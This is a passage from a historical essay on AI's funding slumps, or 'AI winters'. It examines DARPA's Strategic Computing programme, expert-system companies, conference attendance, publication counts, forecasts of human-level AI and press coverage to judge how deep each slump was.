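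Fear of Japan also encouraged American companies to form a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its most ambitious AI project was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to give a program enough everyday knowledge to add new facts on its own. Lenat estimated that it would first take about 2,000 person-years to enter an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge. The larger vision failed, partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent. A private company took over the project in 1994 and has expanded it to 30 million rules. Communications of the ACM puts MCC's spending on Cyc at more than $500 million. This seems too high, because Roland and Shiman put the consortium's entire research budget for 1985 at almost $70 million. At that rate, Cyc would have taken MCC's whole research budget for seven years.

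### What DARPA promised Congress

The best records of the government side of the bust concern Strategic Computing, because DARPA commissioned a history of the programme. The agency later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman, who wrote the history, never got complete access to the files. They found better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. *ARPA and SCI* quotes a passage in which they describe asking participants to name one programme document that they could accept at face value. Nobody could. The official plans are therefore better evidence of what DARPA wanted its sponsors to believe than of what its staff expected.

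Two of DARPA's leaders disagreed about the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to support research on chips, computer designs and AI, and let the results determine which uses were possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for definite products. The October 1983 plan mostly followed Cooper's view. Kahn agreed to supply the timetable Cooper wanted on condition that the document named no authors.

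The plan promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, carry out a reconnaissance mission and report back.

According to the plan, the vehicle would need an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision system would need between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what conventional computers could do. DARPA expected to close these gaps with faster chips and with parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors. It largely assumed that AI programs would make good use of the extra speed.

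The threat from Japan was a stronger argument with Congress than any of the products. When Cooper asked for $50 million to start the programme, Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, recommended spending much more. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and going in the wrong direction. Cooper later said he had still used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

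In 1984, two members of a Defense Science Board panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, questioned whether AI was ready for the uses DARPA had chosen. Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the programme would waste the efforts of a generation of young scientists. Their objections appeared deep inside a report that generally supported the programme, which was already under way by then.

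### The end of the autonomous land vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-ton vehicle and tested it near Denver. It steered partly by finding the edges of the road in video images, which worked on some days and failed on others. Shadows caused trouble, as did dirt that other vehicles left on the road. In autumn, glare from the low sun on polished pebbles in the road surface disrupted the vision system.

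DARPA had committed the company to a series of demonstrations, and a public failure would have been embarrassing. The engineers therefore chose methods they could rely on for the next test, even if they were useless elsewhere. University groups in the same programme were developing more general vision software, but little of it reached the vehicle before the summer of 1986.

By 1987 the vehicle was much better. That summer, a team from Hughes Aircraft used it for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route, and it steered around gullies, bushes and steep slopes. In the official demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, 4 more than the target, and avoided plastic dustbins in the road.

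A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven", because its targets were unrelated to what current research could support. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers. Few researchers wanted to use it, the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and the test bed cost $3 million to $4 million a year. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

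Like the speech programme of the 1970s, the vehicle project ended after meeting its latest target, but that target was modest. Driving at 14 kilometres an hour on a familiar road was far short of crossing open country at 60, and the review convinced DARPA that more demonstrations of this kind would not lead to a vehicle that could do it.

### Budget cuts and the move to high-performance computing

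For several years before DARPA's leaders turned against AI, Strategic Computing received less money than the agency had planned, according to figures from Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The early shortfalls had little to do with AI's results. In 1985 DARPA lost research on a new chip material, among other work, to President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The following year, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act forced automatic cuts across the federal government to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so other defence programmes took larger cuts. Congress also reserved $12 million of Strategic Computing's money for a new computing centre at Syracuse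 University.

AI got through these cuts fairly well. Its share of the programme's budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and rose to $22.9 million in 1987. During 1986, the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. This hurt AI indirectly, because the vehicle and the Navy's battle-management project did not get the expected parallel computers.

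Jacob Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in autumn 1987, made the deeper cuts in AI. He had written that AI had yet to find any general principles and that expert systems worked because of clever programming for special cases. On his first visit to the West Coast contractors, he gave each project leader fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge learned that DARPA would stop funding their expert-system shells when their current contracts ended.

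The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Its spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress.

Schwartz moved money to parallel computing, which looked like a better investment. Stephen Squires, who managed that research, had hoped that the new machines would run intelligent programs, but by the early 1990s he was mainly interested in reaching a trillion operations a second. The work became part of a larger federal programme for high-performance computing, which concentrated on scientific calculation and networks rather than machine intelligence. Strategic Computing disappeared from DARPA's budget in 1993.

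The budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 slowed Strategic Computing's work and stopped new projects, and some people inside the programme believed they explained why it achieved so little. But the cuts do not explain why AI funding fell so much afterwards. DARPA's AI spending fell between 1987 and 1989, a period that includes the year when the programme had more money than ever. *ARPA and SCI* also argues against blaming politics, on the grounds that the faster computers arrived and expert systems could do very little with them. This is persuasive, because the 1983 plan had treated a lack of computing power as one of the main obstacles.

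Still, the size of the cut depended a good deal on who was in charge. Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, was also sceptical of AI at first, but he restored much of the funding after meeting leading researchers and concluding that the field needed DARPA's support. Budget politics had weakened the programme before disappointing results gave Schwartz good reasons to cut AI in particular. Politics isn't needed to explain the commercial bust, because companies had stopped buying for their own reasons.

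### What survived

Rule-based programming survived as part of other software. Senator reports that Oracle and other database makers added it to their products, and that shells became available on ordinary personal computers. Inference's shell influenced CLIPS, a tool NASA developed in the mid-1980s. A market for AI products also remained. Roland and Shiman report that the US Department of Commerce estimated it at about $900 million worldwide in 1994.

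Strategic Computing also left some useful systems, although the pilot's assistant never entered service. The Navy used an expert system called FRESH to monitor its Pacific ships and help assign them to missions. It did work in ninety minutes that had usually taken the staff fifteen hours. Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles continued after DARPA cancelled the Denver vehicle.

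In 1990 the US military used a planning program called DART to help move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War was worth everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* cites a stronger claim by Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI investment within months. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, and any such estimate depends on a guess about what the move would have cost without DART. But the military did use DART for a large and urgent job, and like XCON, it was a specialised tool for a problem its users already had.

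## Membership, attendance and word counts: how large each slump was

The losses at Strategic Computing and the shell companies affected only part of AI. Counts of society members, conference attendees and printed words cover more of the field, so they better measure how far it shrank. They are evidence of a long slump after 1986, but they show AI growing through the 1970s.

### Membership in the 1970s

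The main evidence against a first AI winter is growth in the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 1,241. By mid-1978 it had reached 3,500.

SIGART's membership therefore grew by a factor of 2.8 from 1973 to 1978, or about 23 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent a year over the previous four years. Growth was faster even though 1973 to 1978 is usually considered the darkest part of the first winter.

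ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 per cent a year. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Working back from these figures gives a share of at most about one in forty in 1969.

Comparing SIGART with ACM may overstate how well AI did, because the number of young computer scientists was growing much faster than ACM's membership. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Communications of the ACM. That is growth of about 20 per cent a year, close to SIGART's rate. AI may only have kept its share of a fast-growing subject, though even that would be unusual in a winter.

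### What the leading laboratories lost

The strongest argument for the older view is that membership measures interest rather than funding. Joining SIGART cost very little compared with running a laboratory, so the group could have grown while grants fell. Haigh's two data series for the 1970s, SIGART membership and the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in print, do not measure funding.

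Some leading laboratories did lose funding. ARPA's funding for a robot project at SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) ended, and Peter Hart, an SRI researcher, later became known for his work on expert systems. Cuts at a laboratory like SRI mattered because a few laboratories produced so much of the best-known work. The 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) drew nearly 1,000 people, but MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon dominated it. Six of the nine invited papers came from three of the field's founders (Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy), Simon's former students, or a student of one of those former students.

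Haigh accepts in Communications of the ACM that the leading laboratories may have suffered. The people who worked and trained there were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which may be why the difficulties of a few laboratories came to be seen as those of the whole field. SIGART's bulletin later divided American AI into a few prominent sites, many smaller ones, and scattered researchers in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Many of the new members may have come from this last group, who had no AI grants to lose.

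SIGART's numbers are also weak evidence about Britain, where historians have documented the cuts best. If a hundred British researchers had left, the total of 3,500 would hardly have changed.

Both sides can therefore be right about what they describe. Funding tightened at some leading laboratories in the 1970s, but an AI winter also requires interest to fall, and nobody has produced a count showing that it fell. "Funding squeeze" therefore describes the American experience better. Senator still dates a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 but gives no figures for it.

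### Conference attendance after 1986

The second slump is easy to see in conference attendance. According to Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

The figures probably come from the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects statistics about the field. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) charted attendance from 1984 using numbers collected from conference organisers, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) extended the chart. The link to the AI Index is inferred from the period and the mix of conferences, which fit Haigh's description.

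If this is the right source, the exact year of the peak is uncertain. IJCAI met only every other year, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, held no conference in 1985 because IJCAI was in North America that year. The AI Index filled each year without an IJCAI with the average attendance of the meetings before and after it. The total for 1986 would therefore combine an estimate for IJCAI with AAAI's actual attendance, while the total for 1985 would include no AAAI meeting. Interest could easily have peaked a year earlier or later, but gaps in the conference calendar cannot explain a decline that lasted until 1999.

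Some of the people who stopped attending AAAI conferences had never been researchers. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005), Bruce Buchanan, the association's secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992, credits the expert-systems boom with raising conference attendance. The accompanying captions describe substantial income from trade shows and magazine advertising. When companies stopped buying expert systems, their staff and suppliers had less reason to attend. Falling attendance therefore overstates the loss of researchers, though it is a fair sign that commercial interest had collapsed.

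Attendance also lagged behind improving conditions. AAAI's page on its 1999 conference describes that year as a great time to be in AI, with more jobs in universities, government and industry, and more funding for related technologies. Conference organisers have an incentive to sound optimistic, but if they were right, jobs and funding had begun to return by 1999, when attendance was at its lowest.

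The measured size of the slump also depends on which conferences are counted. Shoham and colleagues included conferences that were leading the field in 2018 and could supply yearly figures. Any conference that closed during the slump is missing, which would make the fall look too small. The fall would look too large if researchers moved to a conference outside the list, because they would seem to have left AI. This likely happened in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases. According to Senator, AAAI sponsored an annual data mining conference from 1995 until the conference became independent in 1999. That conference is not on the AI Index's 2018 list.

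### A recovery at different conferences

In the 1980s, two general conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, dominated the field. By the early 2010s, attendance had spread over about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Many attendees did not consider themselves AI researchers. According to Communications of the ACM, in 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

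The newer conferences then grew quickly. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, six of the seven largest had a total of 27,396 attendees in 2018, nearly four times as many as in 2011. The organisers of NeurIPS, a neural-network conference that began in 1987, expected 13,500 people in 2019, while IJCAI drew 3,015. Shoham and colleagues found little growth after 2012 at conferences on symbolic reasoning.

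The full recovery in the early 2010s therefore covered a wider group of subjects. Counting only symbolic AI would give a longer slump, while including computer vision and machine learning from the start might give a shallower one. Either definition is reasonable, but it should be the same for the peak and the recovery.

The latest figures are even harder to compare with those of 1986. Naylor (2026) reports that 10,000 people attended AAAI's 2026 meeting in Singapore. According to Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), current totals can include people who join online, which makes attending much easier. But organisers told the AI Index that they choose venues more than a year ahead and often have few places, so attendance in a boom may understate how many people want to come.

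### The phrase "artificial intelligence" in print

Google's Ngram Viewer shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books, as a share of all phrases of the same length. "Artificial intelligence" became more common throughout the 1970s, which supports Haigh's argument. But some of the rise may reflect a change of vocabulary, because "automata" and "cybernetics", two older terms for related work, declined sharply over the same years.

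The phrase's only earlier pause came in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age for AI. Mentions in books are therefore a poor guide to funding. Authors who mention AI may be criticising it or writing about its place in science fiction, and a book can take years to write and publish.

The second slump is much too large for these time lags to explain. Mentions of AI rose steeply in the 1980s, and at its peak late in the decade, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s, and "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010, according to Communications of the ACM, mentions of AI were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and still falling.

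By 2010, however, conference attendance had been rising for about a decade and had nearly recovered. The most likely explanation is that much of the work continued under names such as "machine learning". Anyone who relied on the Ngram chart alone would have missed the revival, including the neural-network research behind today's systems.

### Expert systems and language models in paper titles

Senator counted terms in the titles of conference papers, which reflect researchers' work more closely than mentions in books do. Title counts still miss many relevant papers. AAAI's 1983 conference listed 19 papers under "Expert Systems", but only six had "expert" in their titles. A year later, only six papers appeared under that heading, although the commercial boom was still growing.

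In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), for systems already in use. During IAAI's early years, the term "expert systems" disappeared from the titles at AAAI's main conference. Senator's counts for IAAI end in 1996 because the conference began to accept unfinished applications the following year.

| Year | Papers at IAAI | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
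|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

From 1989 to 1993, up to half of the titles contained one of the two words. From 1994 to 1996, the share was at most 27 per cent. The vocabulary of expert systems therefore remained common for about six years after the market began to collapse, perhaps because a company needed time to build a system, put it to use and write a paper about it. Most years had fewer than twenty papers, so small changes in the share mean little.

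The number of papers fell by almost half between 1989 and 1993, but the slump may not have been the only cause. Phil Klahr, who chaired the 1993 programme, reported a significant drop in submissions. According to AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (1993), the drop suggested that academic submission rules did not work for a conference of this kind. If so, some companies had working systems but did not want to write scholarly papers about them.

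Senator made a similar count for large language models, the neural networks trained on huge amounts of text that underlie today's chatbots. They appeared in one paper title at AAAI's main conference in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The counts may be off by a few papers, but the rise is much larger than that. At IAAI in 2025, four of the nine papers on applications already in use had language models in their titles.

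Senator concludes that research interest in language models is far greater than interest in expert systems was at their height. This is true of the number of papers, but the conference has also grown far larger. It accepted 1,150 papers for 2019 alone, according to Shoham and colleagues. A proper comparison would need each subject's share of all papers. A later fall in the number of titles that mention language models would not necessarily show declining interest, because researchers may stop naming a technology once everyone uses it.

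### Turing Awards

AI researchers won three of the first ten Turing Awards: Minsky in 1969, McCarthy in 1971, and Newell and Simon jointly in 1975. Nobody else won for AI until 1994, when Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared the award. None of the next sixteen awards, from 1995 to 2010, was for AI, a gap that Communications of the ACM treats as part of the AI winter. Those awards went to work in areas such as databases, cryptography and networking.

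These gaps between awards are weak evidence for the timing of a slump. The first gap, from 1976 to 1993, was longer than the second and covered the entire expert-systems boom. The award that ended it came in the middle of the slump. Prizes usually recognise work that is many years old, so the lack of awards after 1995 may partly reflect a judgement on the AI of the 1970s and 1980s.

AI had already produced work worth a prize before the second gap began. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, won in 2011 for putting AI on a new statistical basis. He had published the main book on this work in 1988, so all sixteen committees during the gap could have considered it.

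### Where AI kept growing

AI became a more secure part of university teaching just as the market for expert systems collapsed. ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, offered a course on AI only as an advanced option. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computing, and the 1991 curriculum recommended about nine lecture hours on the area for all computer science students. These were committee recommendations that universities did not have to follow, but they suggest that computer scientists still considered the subject worth teaching. Research was more vulnerable because grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and recently qualified researchers.

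The slump was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to a 2018 article by Y. Shin cited in Communications of the ACM. American membership lists, English-language books and AAAI's conferences would show little of this growth. Haigh expects historians to reassess the story once they look beyond Britain and the United States. South Korea is only one country, but it shows that the failure of the American expert-systems market did not force every government to cut AI spending.

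## Forecasts, press coverage and labels: how expectations changed

Forecasts that give a date for human-level AI show changes in expectations more directly than counts of members and papers, which measure interest. People can stay interested in a field after they stop expecting much from it. The surviving forecasts suggest that by 1972, before Lighthill's report came out, many researchers already thought human-level AI was decades away. Too few forecasts survive from the 1980s and 1990s to show how the crash of 1987 affected the predicted dates.

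### Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon made the most famous early forecasts. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Communications of the ACM quotes another version from the same year, in which he predicted that the technical means to replace people in every role in an organisation would exist in "much less than 25 years". Both deadlines passed before the slump of 1987.

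Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and concluded that people often exaggerate the early hype. Simon's next sentences were about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines each end up with the jobs they are relatively best at. He expected people to keep work on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on meeting customers in person. This softens his economic forecast, but his technical forecast still covers all human work.

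In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky making an even bolder forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but the quotation may have been invented. Minsky denied saying it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

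The mathematician I.J. Good predicted advances in machine intelligence several times, so we can follow how his expectations changed. In 1962 he guessed that in 1978 machines would start designing better machines and so set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The wait had grown from 16 years to 24, although the two forecasts describe slightly different events. This change came three years before Lighthill's report.

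Other scientists had never shared the optimism. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who later led the committee on machine translation, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from neural networks for a decade or two, though he thought the research had a long-term future.

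Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI. Optimists had more reason to publish a date, so the famous forecasts probably make the field look more confident than it was.

### The 1972 poll of computer scientists

A poll is less likely to pick out the optimists. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The article lists Lighthill's report as forthcoming.

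One question was how long it would take to build a computer system as intelligent as an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the following answers, which add up to slightly over 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Expected wait | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer to the 1972 poll at 50 years, compared with 30 to 40 in almost all later surveys. The 1972 researchers therefore seem, if anything, more cautious than later ones, but the difference may come partly from the poll's format. It apparently offered only five answers, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. If the middle group's views were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, close to the later surveys.

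The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself or how many people refused to take part. Muehlhauser adds that the respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. Still, a collection of predictions that Grace compared with the poll includes only eleven others from before 1980.

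Answers to the poll may also be more candid than speeches and interviews. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a study of AI researchers' attitudes in the 1970s, describes how threats to funding affected what they said in public about the future. Michie published only totals, so respondents had less reason to worry about how a sponsor would read their answers.

At least 59 per cent of the answers were too optimistic, even though the group was far more cautious than Simon. The twenty-year forecasts were for 1992 and the fifty-year ones for 2022, and no computer had the general intelligence of an adult by either date. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.

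### What collections of forecasts can show

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. The gap covers the whole expert-systems boom and the slump that followed, so no known survey shows how the slump changed the dates researchers predicted. The alternative is to collect predictions that individuals happened to publish.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year given a 50 per cent chance. Some predictions were about machines slightly below or far above human level, and he did not adjust their dates.

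Armstrong and Sotala then measured how far ahead each predicted date was when the prediction was made. The date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most made before the winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and these showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that newer forecasts probably had the same faults as the old ones.

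Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how a person had reached the prediction. It marked forecasts that rested on expert authority, so an expert who used a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

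Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Of the AI researchers' predictions, 27 per cent were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent of the futurists' and 54 per cent of those from people working specifically on human-level AI. The groups differ, although each is small.

The finding about failed forecasts is also weak because a prediction can only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. This excludes every long-range forecast made in recent decades, so a collection of failed forecasts will contain mostly short-range ones, whatever forecasters in general believed.

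Muehlhauser objects that the collection draws heavily on three groups. Of the 65 forecasts he sorted from an edited version, about 70 per cent came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. (He lists 5, 18 and 23 forecasts for these groups and 29 for others, which adds up to 75, so the last figure should probably be 19.) The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to the same futurists, and searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

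Only three predictions in the collection were made between 1971 and 1992. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate the growth of computing power. Three forecasts are too few to show whether researchers' predictions became more accurate after the cuts of the 1970s.

The expected wait did not clearly get longer either. It was 42 to 50 years in 1972, depending on how we read the poll, and usually 30 to 40 years in the surveys that began in 2005. But in the 1970s researchers largely stopped giving dates, or gave ranges too wide to be wrong. In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years and would need conceptual breakthroughs first. According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Roger Schank told the 1984 panel on the "dark ages" of AI that ten years earlier he had expected to solve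 his chosen problems within a decade, but that he now might not solve them in fifty years.

This caution lasted into the next boom. Muehlhauser judges that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow jobs. Senior researchers warned against even that. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that the fad might create romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

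The crash of 1987 therefore mainly reset the expectation that companies would soon make money from expert systems, since little optimism about human-level AI remained. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that in 1993 the AAAI was still dealing with unmet expectations from the boom and worries about a winter. One of its tasks was to predict realistically what AI could contribute over the next ten years.

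### New York Times coverage from 1986

Press coverage offers a continuous record through the second slump. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

Three paid workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed, including concern about a lack of progress. Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs that the workers rated, on average, as related to AI, then counted articles as a share of everything the newspaper published that year.

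Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned lack of progress peaked in 1988, when the newspaper reported that the industry was cutting back because it had failed to keep its promises.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Reporters reacted to the slump mainly by writing less about AI. Pessimistic articles were never in the majority, so if readers lost confidence, it was probably because AI had dropped out of the news.

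The measure of mood is fairly rough. Workers agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70 per cent on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as raising a specific concern if even one of the three workers ticked the box for it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about 81 per cent of the ticks were correct. Requiring two workers to tick the box removed the incorrect ticks but also lost 41 per cent of the correct ones. The 1988 peak fits the other evidence, but its exact height is not very reliable.

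The New York Times record also starts too late to show how high expectations rose in the boom. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977. The record therefore cannot show whether the mood changed after the British cuts of 1973.

At the 1984 panel, Schank called the press completely irrelevant and worried about large companies instead. Many had filled their new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He predicted that when these groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department, and research would suffer as a result.

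### Scoring the worst case of 1984

Drew McDermott opened the same panel with a worst case for the next five years, though he thought it unlikely and did not expect even a milder version. Comparing each part of his scenario with events up to about 1993 shows that it was less accurate than Communications of the ACM has since claimed. The magazine wrote that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as he had described.

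| McDermott's worst case | What had happened by about 1993 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll | The vehicle drove, but DARPA abandoned the project at the end of 1987; the programme left the budget in 1993 | Partly right |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | The original goals were fading, though the work improved Japan's computing infrastructure | Mostly right |
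| Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | The project's goals faded gradually, with no sudden exit | Wrong |
| Every start-up fails | Most disappeared, but IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group survived | Mostly right |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies gave up, but others were still presenting new applications | Partly right |
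| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became scarcer, but DARPA still spent roughly $30 million on AI and robotics in 1989 | Wrong |
| Everybody hurriedly renames their research | Many people did, but over many years | Partly right |

The evidence on Japan is the thinnest. The archived encyclopedia article *AI winter* gives only "the 1990s" as the date when the Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared.

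McDermott was right about the direction of events and where trouble would start. Most of his errors came from sweeping words such as "every", "all" and "anything", partly because he was describing a worst case. Later writers who treat his description as an account of what happened make the slump sound more complete than it was.

Another speaker, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, expected a shake-out among machine makers and expert-system companies, which happened. He also expected government funding to continue and probably grow. It did grow until 1988, but by then DARPA had begun to cut its own spending on AI. Asked whether the agency might drop a subject again, as it had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s, Ohlander said there was no chance. He had not been there at the time, but based on conversations with people who knew about it, he believed DARPA had sacrificed the speech programme for newer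 projects.

John McDermott, who had built XCON, doubted that disappointment would drive sponsors away. Buyers might misjudge what the programs could do, how much training the builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often a finished system would make mistakes, but he thought they would simply become better informed. Many did, and what they learned about the cost of maintaining expert systems gave them a good reason to stop buying them.

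### New names for AI work

Some people in the field began renaming their work before the slump. A man from one of the fifty largest American companies told the 1984 panel that his group of four was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI", which he called managing expectations. A mathematician in the audience, who had seen jobs in his field disappear in the late 1960s, told the younger researchers that they could always call themselves computer scientists.

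After the crash, some of the new names referred to techniques that hadn't changed. According to Communications of the ACM, companies in the 1990s used the name "business logic" to sell automated decision-making based on written rules, which they would have called an expert system ten years earlier. Similar rules became central to network security. Buyers who distrusted AI could therefore still pay for its methods.

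Stigma only partly explains the use of the label "machine learning". Many researchers had worked under that name, or under "pattern recognition", since the 1950s and 1960s, often in engineering departments, and had never considered their work a branch of AI. When neural networks revived, their developers had two reasons to keep the label. The winter had given "artificial intelligence" a bad name, and supporters of symbolic AI still dominated societies such as the AAAI, where neural-network researchers felt less at home.

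Some choices of name had little to do with AI's reputation. IBM never classed its statistical work on speech recognition as AI, even in the 1970s, when ARPA was funding such research as AI. In 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its Department of Artificial Intelligence with computer science and cognitive science to form a School of Informatics. The new name covered all three subjects, so it is poor evidence that the university was embarrassed by AI.

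The term "artificial intelligence" still carried a stigma into the 2010s, but not everyone avoided it. IBM advertised Watson as artificial intelligence in 2011, when most developers of neural networks were still calling their work machine learning, deep learning or big data. The term came back into general use for neural networks only after they had succeeded. People's expectations of "AI" in the 1990s and 2000s can therefore differ considerably from their expectations of the technology itself.

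### Correction or overcorrection

Expectations of expert systems were too high, and they fell by about the right amount. The programs did not become the general replacement for specialists that their sellers had promised, but rule-based software kept doing the narrower jobs it was good at. By 1972, researchers had moved away from the founders' predicted dates for human-level AI, but most of those polled still expected it too soon, so their answers show no sign of overcorrection.

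The clearest overcorrection was about neural networks, where expectations stayed too low for a long time. Elaine Rich dismissed attempts to build learning programs from random networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, one of the two leading textbooks of its time, on the grounds that none had succeeded. In 1996 a neural network from Bell Laboratories went into commercial machines that read cheques. In 2009 Hinton and two students matched in a few months a speech-recognition system that Microsoft had been developing for more than ten years.

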